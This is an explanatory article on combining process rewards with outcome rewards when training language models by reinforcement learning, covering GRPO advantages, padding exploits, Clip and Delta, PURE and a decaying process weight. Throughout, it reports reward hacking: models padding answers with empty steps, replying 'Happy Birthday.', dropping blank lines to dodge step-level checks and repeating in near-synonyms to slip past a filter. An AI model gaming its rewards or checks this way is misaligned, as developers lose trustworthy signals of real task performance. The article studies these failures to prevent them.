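# Combining process rewards with outcome rewards: gating methods and reward hacking

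## Outcome rewards, process rewards and why they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly for multi-step tasks, such as mathematics and programming.

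The simplest reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on the final result, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier is the check that produces this reward, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of unit tests for a program. A process reward scores the intermediate work, which can mean the reasoning steps, the calls to outside tools, or the whole path to the answer. Many training recipes use both, which carries some risk because a model can learn to raise its process reward while its answers get worse. A gate is a rule meant to reduce this risk by deciding when, or how strongly, the process reward counts. "Gated fusion" is a loose name for this family of reward rules and doesn't refer to any single paper's method.

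### One problem, scored both ways

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks the next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally describes an outcome reward as one given only at the last token, and a step-level process reward as one given at the end of each step.

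In a simple example, a model is asked how many pens are left if three boxes hold four pens each and Ana gives two pens away. The answer is 10, and the model might write any of these three responses.

| Response | Outcome reward | Step scores | Process reward (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 4 = 12; 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| B: 3 + 4 = 7; so 10 pens are left | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| C: 3 × 4 = 12; 12 − 2 = 9 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

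A and B get the same outcome reward but different process rewards. The process reward also gives C some credit for a sound first step. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes methods that take the minimum or the product of the step scores instead of averaging them, and either would give C a score of 0.

Step scores can come from four sources. One is a process reward model (PRM), which developers train on labelled steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution. They counted the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Labels can also be generated automatically. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels that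 record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record how much it contributes to reaching the right answer.

A judge model is a language model instructed to read and grade the solution. A rubric narrows the judge's task to a written list of criteria, such as "multiplies the boxes by the pens in each", which the judge marks one by one. A plain rule can also check for the expected intermediate result, here the number 12. This takes little compute but is rather crude. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human step labels did better than one trained on labels from this kind of string matching.

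### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Most of the methods that combine the two rewards build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses, and each response i gets a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

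Training makes a response's tokens more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. With an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it belongs to a useful step.

Suppose a group of four responses earns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead, but the difference disappears for large groups. *SPPO* (2026) gives the general form for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct response gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). GRPO therefore gives a correct response a larger advantage when fewer responses in the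 group are correct.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of its algorithm for process rewards. A PRM scores every step of every response in the group, the algorithm normalises all these scores together, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A simpler method is to reduce the process reward to one number per response and include it in r_i with the outcome reward.

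### Groups with equal rewards

If all responses in a group earn the same reward, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group. The model may still change slightly, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Agrawal and colleagues point out that only this penalty affects the policy on such groups.

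How often does it happen? If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useless group is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard problem with p = 0.05 and a group of G = 8, the first term is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the second is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.663, so about two-thirds of groups are wasted. At p = 0.5, about 0.8% would be. Larger groups reduce the waste. With 64 responses per question, the number *DeepSeekMath* used for its 7-billion-parameter model, the wasted share at p = 0.05 falls to just under 4%, but this requires eight times as many samples.

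Real training sets contain many such problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One epoch of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 41.7% and 79.2% and improved even less. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a better model will also leave fewer problems wholly unsolved.

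This is the first reason to add a process reward. Eight wrong answers are rarely equally bad, and a process reward can rank them. Response C above, for example, would rank above one that went wrong from the start. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several other remedies, including DAPO, which discards groups with equal rewards and samples again, and GRESO, which predicts which prompts will be useless and skips them. DAPO needs extra sampling to get informative groups, while GRESO saves computation, but neither extracts any information from the failed attempts.

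### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The second reason is response B. An outcome reward pays it in full, so training makes whatever produced it more likely.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, for at most five epochs. They trained another to imitate human-written solutions for 70 training steps, which counts as process supervision because the model learns from the worked steps. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Annotators read 200 correct answers from each and found mistakes in the reasoning of 19.8% and 11.4% respectively. This gap is suggestive at best, because the rates depend on how many annotators had to find a mistake.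 If both had to, the rates were 7.9% and 4.8%; if one was enough, they were 31.7% and 18.0%. Training against a learned reward model lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 5.5%, and a reward model trained only on final-answer labels did about as well as one trained on step labels. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

In a more recent study of harder mathematics, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on an outcome reward for 200 steps. They had annotators examine its false positives, meaning correct answers with unsound derivations. The false positives fell into six types. One example of these errors is checking a rule for n = 1 and declaring it proved. Another type is the Miracle Step, where the correct answer appears after a derivation that doesn't lead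 to it.

To investigate where the answer comes from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems with Miracle Steps, it was listed 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other false positives. This fits the idea that the model remembers answers from its earlier training and jumps to them when the derivation fails, though the researchers claim only a correlation.

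Their remedy is the Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, writes a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw. A second 4-billion-parameter model learns to score solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10. This score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, becomes the reward. Everything else in the 200-step training run stays the same.

The study counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 sampled responses has the right answer and a judge accepts its reasoning. By this measure, the outcome-trained model solved 26.7% of problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

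These effects are large, but the study has limitations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the rubrics, was again the judge of the reasoning. It agreed well with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and showed no preference for the rubric-trained model in a manual check, but the study could not separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher. The main comparison uses one 4-billion-parameter model per reward, with an 8-billion pair in the appendix, and there seems to be no independent replication. Most important here, the rubric score *replaced* the outcome reward, so the study is good evidence that scoring the process can improve reasoning, but much weaker evidence about how to combine the two scores.

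### Reward hacking

A rubric score is still a proxy for what the developer wants. Of the solutions that the Rubric Reward Model gave full marks, 17.6% were false positives, and a model in training can learn to game the rubric by producing more solutions like these.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average training reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) the average true reward, the one that measures what the developer actually wants. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

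$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the training reward prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

Reward hacking can occur even in the pens example. Suppose the developer wants both a right answer and valid reasoning, so that only response A has any true value, but trains on the outcome reward. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both the training reward and the true one. A policy that always writes B averages 1 on the training reward and 0 on the true one. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore doubles the training reward while eliminating all the true value. Process rewards can fail in the same way. If the developer wants right answers, a process reward that scores C above B favors a wrong answer over a right one.

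By this definition, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy may choose at random, as language models do, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Hackability means that hacking is possible, and only experiments can show whether it happens in a given training run. In practice, "reward hacking" usually means that the training reward goes up while the result we want gets worse. This can happen late and suddenly, after a period in which both were improving.

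### Is the second reward redundant?

Some developers have decided that an explicit process reward is not worth the effort. DeepSeek tried PRMs early in its work on the R1 reasoning model but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned process reward leads to reward hacking and needs continual retraining. The survey by Liu and colleagues also finds the advantage of PRMs less clear in reinforcement learning than in picking the best of several finished solutions.

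Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, go further and argue that outcome-only GRPO already contains a process reward. Their proof relies on responses that begin with the same tokens. If the correct response in the earlier group, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, shares its opening with one of the wrong ones, the shared tokens get an advantage of 1.73 from one response and −0.58 from the other, an average of 0.58. An opening with a reward of 0.5 would get the same advantage, and 0.5 is the success rate of the two responses that start with it. GRPO therefore treats each shared opening as a step and scores it by how often it led to a correct answer. The equivalence is exact if the loss averages over all tokens in the group and the model is updated once per batch.

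Shared openings are also common. The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one for 1,675 steps with groups of six responses and one for 275 steps with groups of 36. All but 12 of the 6,700 groups in the first run had some overlap, as did all 1,100 in the second. This is a weak test, since two responses overlap if they start with the same word, but the shared portion did grow as training went on. The researchers also found a flaw in the hidden scores, which count an opening once for every response that shares it. Correcting for this beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 training steps and one run per setting. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on larger models.

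The theorem is correct, but both reasons for adding a second reward remain. The hidden process reward is always an average of outcome rewards. In a group of eight wrong answers, every such average is 0, so the model still has nothing to learn from. An opening also scores just as well when the model jumps from it to a remembered answer as when it derives the answer properly. Without a separate process reward, GRPO gives finer credit only within groups that already contain both right and wrong answers.

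## What happens when the process score is added to the outcome reward

The simplest way to use both rewards is to add them. In a weighted sum, each response earns

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda R_{\text{process}}$$

where λ is the process-reward weight. No condition decides when the second term counts. Developers who have several objectives to balance usually settle for a fixed sum of this kind, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field. They also warn that every added reward term gives the model something new to exploit.

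### How padding outweighs a correct answer

When the process and outcome rewards are added, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The severity of this problem depends on how the developer combines the step scores into one process reward. Suppose the developer sums them, the process reward has a weight λ of 1, every step scores 0.8, and a correct answer adds 1. A correct three-step solution then earns 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, while a wrong answer with twenty padded steps earns 0 + 20 × 0.8 = 16.

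If these two responses are in a GRPO group with two short wrong answers that earn 2.4 each, the mean reward is 6.05 and the standard deviation is about 5.76. The padded response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the correct one gets −0.46, so training on this group makes the only correct response less likely.

Reducing the weight on the process score only increases the number of steps a wrong answer needs to earn more than a correct one. At λ = 0.01, the correct solution earns 1.024, and a wrong answer earns more once it has over 128 steps. Every positive weight has such a threshold, and only a limit on response length can keep the model from reaching it.

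Averaging the step scores works better. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, so does their average, and any λ below 1 then ranks every correct response above every wrong one. This doesn't limit the size of the learning signal, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify a small process reward. Padding can also still raise the average. A solution with one good step (0.8) and one bad step (0) averages 0.4, but adding eight padding steps that score 0.8 each raises the average to 0.72. VeriGate avoids the trade-off between the two rewards by using the process score only in groups whose outcome rewards are all equal.

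### When an added reward is harmless

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. In a well-known case from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward on every lap, because it gained reward when it moved towards the goal and lost none when it moved away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that cannot cause this. It starts from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

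$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training of language models sets it to 1. The added rewards along a response with n steps then telescope:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate potentials cancel. The starting state s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for every response in the group. If the developer also gives every finished response a potential of 0, each total shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking doesn't change.

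For example, the potential might be 0.5 for the prompt, 0.8 after every step except the last, and 0 after the last. In a three-step response, the rewards are then 0.3, 0 and −0.8, which add up to −0.5. In a twenty-step response, the first reward is 0.3, the next eighteen are 0 and the last is −0.8, so the total is still −0.5 and padding the response doesn't increase it. The added reward can still speed up learning, since some feedback arrives before the final result.

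A learned step score doesn't cancel in this way. A PRM adds a score for each step and later steps don't subtract it, so the total grows with the number of steps. A developer could make the scores cancel by using the PRM's score as the potential Φ, but this would defeat one of the purposes of a process reward. Potential-based shaping is harmless because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but for the same reason it cannot train a model to favor a properly derived answer over a lucky one when both get the same outcome reward.

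Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Like the hackability result of Skalse and colleagues, this shows only that harm is possible.

### Clip and Delta

An early experiment with summed step scores went badly. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters) for five epochs. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second model to predict future reward. The reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the PRM's step scores, each at most 1.

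| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58% |
| Outcome plus summed step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16% |
| Outcome plus normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66% |
| Outcome plus normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36% |
| Outcome plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Outcome plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Outcome plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

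When the step scores were summed, the model's accuracy fell below its untrained level within one epoch. Its responses grew longer and filled with needless steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, without doing either. Later steps were single words or emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but every positive score adds to the sum, and the response's total reached 146.42.

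The way Gao and colleagues labelled their training data may explain the high scores for empty steps. They had a model continue each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty step does little to lower the chance of reaching that answer, so it would often be counted as correct.

They proposed two repairs. Clip sets a threshold η and replaces each step score r_k with

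$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With η = 0.7, for example, a step that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.5. No step can get a positive reward, so adding twenty padding steps that each score 0.8 doesn't change the total. The model can increase its total process reward only by avoiding steps that score below 0.7.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. In a response with K steps, step k earns r_k − r_{k+1}, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score r_{K−1} and the last step earns no process reward. The sum over the whole response is

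$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

Each score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is r₁, which is at most 1 however many steps the model writes. In the padding example, the process total drops from 16 to 0.8.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it can still change which policy is best. Summing its rewards from step k onward leaves r_k, so PPO credits each step with its own score plus the outcome reward, and that score depends on what the model chose to write. Delta also leaves a small incentive to pad, because the last step gets credit only for the outcome, while an extra step before it can get up to 1 more. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no clipped score is above 0.

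More familiar remedies did less well in a separate test, in which Gao and colleagues inserted repetition into a correct solution. The repetitive version could still score higher than the original with either a fixed penalty per step or division by the number of steps.

There is fairly good evidence that Clip and Delta stabilise training, since the plain sum failed by a wide margin, but weaker evidence that they make a PRM worth having. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, combining the PRM with the outcome reward through Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points compared with the outcome reward alone, when the model always picked its most likely next token. With random sampling, accuracy rose by 0.41 to 1.84 points. Gao and colleagues report one result per setting and no repeated runs, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

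### PURE and the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to the standard way reinforcement learning assigns credit, which gives each step the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of these rewards instead. Steps after the lowest-scoring one get no credit because they can no longer change the minimum.

Suppose three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4, where a negative score marks an error. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the credits are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.4. The first step gets positive credit although it led to an error, and so does the third, which carries on after the error. PURE instead gives credits of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.

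In practice PURE keeps the usual code and changes only the rewards. Each step score becomes

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the weights in a response add up to 1, so twenty steps that each score 0.8 total 0.8, the same as one such step. Cheng and colleagues set T = 0.1, which puts almost all the weight on the lowest score.

This limits the process reward, but the weighted sum can still give a wrong answer a higher total than a correct one. If λ is 1, a correct answer whose worst step scores −0.5 earns 0.5, while a wrong answer whose worst step scores 0.8 earns 0.8.

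Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, and used it to train three models. Qwen2.5-7B ran for 1,000 training steps and the two models specialised in mathematics ran for 500, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The researchers trained one version of each model with verifier rewards only, one with PRM scores only, and one with PRM scores on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and verifier rewards on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

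| Model | Untrained | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM plus verifier on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The mixture performed best on all three models. The versions with a PRM also matched the verifier-only version's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, in about 30% as many steps.

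The mixture's largest gain over the verifier, an average of 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes mostly from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged about 46.0% and the verifier about 45.3%. The mixture's advantage on the other two models doesn't depend on AMC23. There seems to be only one training run per setting, and each score comes from the best checkpoint saved during that run. This favours unstable methods, because it hides any later drop in accuracy.

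When Cheng and colleagues used the ordinary sum of step scores, training collapsed at step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the PRM and outcome rewards combined. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. The model had learned to write planning steps, which scored well, and to avoid attempting a solution, which risked an error and a low score.

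Minimum-form credit delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With the PRM alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained normally until step 270. Then its process reward rose while its verifier reward, which the researchers recorded but didn't use for training, fell sharply. The model had begun answering mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scored these phrases as openings, with no information that the response ended there. All the PRM-only runs eventually developed this problem. Taking the minimum cannot prevent it, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step. Training on both process and verifier rewards stayed stable, presumably because an empty response gets no verifier reward.

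Another exploit came from the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. The PRM treated each block of text between blank lines as one step. When Cheng and colleagues used the average reward per step as the baseline, responses with more steps lost more reward. The model stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM treated its whole solution as a single step and could no longer check it piece by piece.

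Training on the combined reward could also fail. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process reward doubled, training looked healthy for 360 steps. At step 361, some of the responses that the verifier marked correct became long and highly repetitive, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried using an automatic check for repeated text to give such responses a reward of 0, but the model then learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the check missed. They blame the collapse on the verifier accepting repetitive answers. The doubled process reward may also have contributed, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

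### A fixed and a decaying weight in video editing

A model answers a mathematics problem in one response, whereas an agent may take dozens of turns, each with its own tool calls. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared reward rules for an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts at each task. They tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

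There were four types of task. In Content Selection the model picks the right shots from a pool, in Narrative Sequencing it puts shots in order, and in Rough Cut it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut it chooses dialogue, music and transitions and renders the result. The untrained model averaged 87 turns on Fine Cut, compared with 15 to 22 on the other tasks.

The outcome reward, from 0 to 1, depends only on the finished edit. A fixed rule scores selection and sequencing, a judge model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scores Fine Cut, and Rough Cut combines the two. The process reward comes from a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which marks each turn −1, 0 or 1 three times, and the marks are then averaged. The two rewards meet as advantages:

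$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here r_{i,t} is the average mark for turn t of attempt i, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the marks at turn t across attempts at the same task. A turn's mark affects the credit for that turn only, so good marks don't add up over an attempt as they do in the padding example.

One run used the outcome reward alone. A second kept the weight λ at 0.5 throughout, and a third started at 0.5 but lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The scores below are averages over four tests of each final model. A truncated attempt is one that hit a limit, such as the maximum of 100 turns.

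| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Truncated attempts | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |

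(The 0.46 follows from the overall score and the other three.)

Adding the process score at a fixed weight produced less than half the gain of outcome-only training. On Content Selection, the model scored worse than before training, about the same as if it had selected every shot in the pool (0.478). During training, the process reward kept rising, while the outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end, the model made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. It kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before submitting an edit.

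Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward encouraged habits that were useful at first, such as looking at the footage and reasoning about it, and that the model later overdid them. The judge's scoring rules make this plausible. A turn that uncovers relevant new information scores 1, while routine file operations score 0, so another look at the footage can score higher than finishing the job. This can happen even if the process reward doesn't add up over turns, as long as it makes one more inspection more attractive than finishing each time the model chooses between them.

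### Why the process reward still helped on the longest tasks

On Fine Cut, even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training, by 0.239 to 0.201. The likely reason is that an outcome reward gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, and this works badly when good and bad turns mix. To measure the mixing, Zhao and colleagues had the process judge mark the untrained model's turns. They then computed

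$$\frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

for n₊ good turns and n₋ bad ones. The result is 0 when all the marked turns are of one kind and 1 when there are equally many of both. Fine Cut scored 0.651 and the other types between 0.297 and 0.390. About 36% of Fine Cut turns were bad and 17% good. When such an attempt does well overall, outcome-only training reinforces the bad turns together with the good ones. A process reward can tell them apart.

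The shorter tasks had less to tell apart and gave the model more room to waste turns. The fixed weight raised the average length of Narrative Sequencing attempts from 32 turns to 85, and that of Fine Cut attempts from 65 to 85.

The explanation fits the results, but Zhao and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. The judge that measured the mixing also supplied the process reward, and Fine Cut is the only task type scored entirely by judge models. The two judges are different models, but both belong to the Gemini family, so a shared bias toward certain edits could account for part of the gain.

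### Lowering the weight to zero

The third run kept λ at 0.5 through update 20 and then followed a cubic curve,

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

for updates u between 20 and 30. The weight drops quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 the model learned from the outcome reward alone. It finished with the best overall score, 0.447, and kept much of the closer inspection that the process reward had taught it. It viewed 130 images per attempt, against 84 after outcome-only training. Truncation didn't go away entirely, and at 6.2% it remained about twenty times as common as with the outcome reward alone.

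Fine Cut tasks account for nearly nine-tenths of the temporary process reward's overall advantage over outcome-only training. On the three shorter task types, the temporary process reward averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559, which is practically a tie. Most of the evidence for the temporary reward therefore comes from just 26 tasks.

The study also used one training run per reward rule, all with the same random seed. Testing each model four times reduces the noise in its score but doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The decayed run isn't fully independent, because it started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20. Sharing those updates makes the comparison between the two runs cleaner, but it also means the useful early phase happened only once, and a different first 20 updates might have left less to preserve. The study dates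 from October 2026 and appears not to have been replicated yet.

The choice of updates 20 to 30 is a further weakness. Zhao and colleagues picked this window after watching the outcome reward fall in the fixed-weight run, so they knew roughly when the process reward would stop helping. They report no other window and give no rule for finding one in advance. Someone training a different model would have to guess the timing or let one run fail first.

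## Why lowering the weight is an unreliable protection

A developer could give the process reward a small weight from the start instead of guessing when to remove it, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo that weight. At λ = 0.01, a process score between 0 and 1 adds at most a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer before that division.

### How the weight cancels

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trace the problem to groups in which no response is correct. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers and one of them earns an auxiliary reward of 1, for example because it is short. After weighting, that response has a reward of λ and the other seven have 0. The mean is λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the short response gets an advantage of

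$$\frac{\lambda - \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The weight λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. The advantage is 0.4375 / 0.165 at λ = 0.5 and 0.00875 / 0.0033 at λ = 0.01, which both come to about √7. Only a weight of exactly zero removes the effect. At any positive weight, GRPO reinforces the short wrong answer as strongly as it would reinforce a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones in a group without auxiliary rewards.

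Implementations often add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this rarely stops the weight from cancelling. An ε of 10⁻⁶, for example, is negligible next to 0.0033. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) separately derives the same effect for groups in which every response earns the full answer reward. The weight again approximately cancels as long as the weighted spread of the auxiliary scores is much larger than ε.

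The weight does matter in mixed groups. Suppose one response is correct but long and gets a reward of 1, another is wrong but short and gets λ, and the other six get 0. At λ = 0.5, the short wrong answer has an advantage of 0.90. At λ = 0.01, its advantage is −0.35, about the same as that of the other wrong answers. A low weight therefore works only when the group contains a correct answer to compare with.

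The same calculation applies when the auxiliary reward isn't 0 or 1. If a PRM gives seven of eight wrong solutions an average step score of 0.50 and the eighth 0.52, the eighth gets an advantage of √7 at any positive λ. This is useful if the eighth solution is better, but if the 0.02 difference is noise, GRPO amplifies it just as much.

The smaller of Li and colleagues' two main models initially got 6.8% of its answers right, so early in training, at least 57% of its groups of eight would have no correct answers.

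### When the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues also prove that adding the two rewards with equal weight can lead a model to abandon correctness. Their proof uses a simplified setting with one prompt and three possible actions. Action a₀ earns neither reward, a₁ is aimed at the auxiliary reward, and a₂ at the outcome reward. Each reward is either 0 or 1, and the table gives the probability of each result.

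| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Outcome only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility η is the chance that one response earns both rewards. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that a₂ produces a correct answer when it doesn't earn both. The key assumption is that a₁ always earns the auxiliary reward, while a₂ may earn neither reward.

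Theorem 1 covers symmetric rules for combining the two rewards. A symmetric rule gives the same score for receiving only the outcome reward as for receiving only the auxiliary reward, a higher score for either than for neither, and at least as high a score for both as for one. The plain sum is such a rule. For these rules, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of a₁ to 1, whatever the starting probabilities.

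For instance, let η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, so that a₂ is correct 91% of the time and a₁ only 10%. Under the plain sum, a₁ still earns more on average, 1.10 against 1.01. Li and colleagues started this example with a₂ nine times as likely as a₁. The probability of a₂ rose at first, but after 10,235 updates the probability of a₁ had reached 99%.

The proof first compares a₁ and a₂ under the same random draws. In a joint success, both actions earn the same reward. Otherwise a₁ always earns one reward, while a₂ earns one only with probability ρ, so a₁ never does worse. If the rest of the group is held fixed, raising a response's reward cannot lower its advantage. Therefore a₁ has a higher average advantage than a₂, and a₀ never has a higher average advantage than either.

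Advantages within a group sum to zero, so a₁ has a positive average advantage and a₀ a negative one, and a₀'s probability gradually falls toward zero. Once only a₁ and a₂ are left, a₂'s average advantage must be negative, and a₁'s probability rises toward one. This can take a long time because each action's update is also multiplied by its current probability, which gives a common action a temporary lead.

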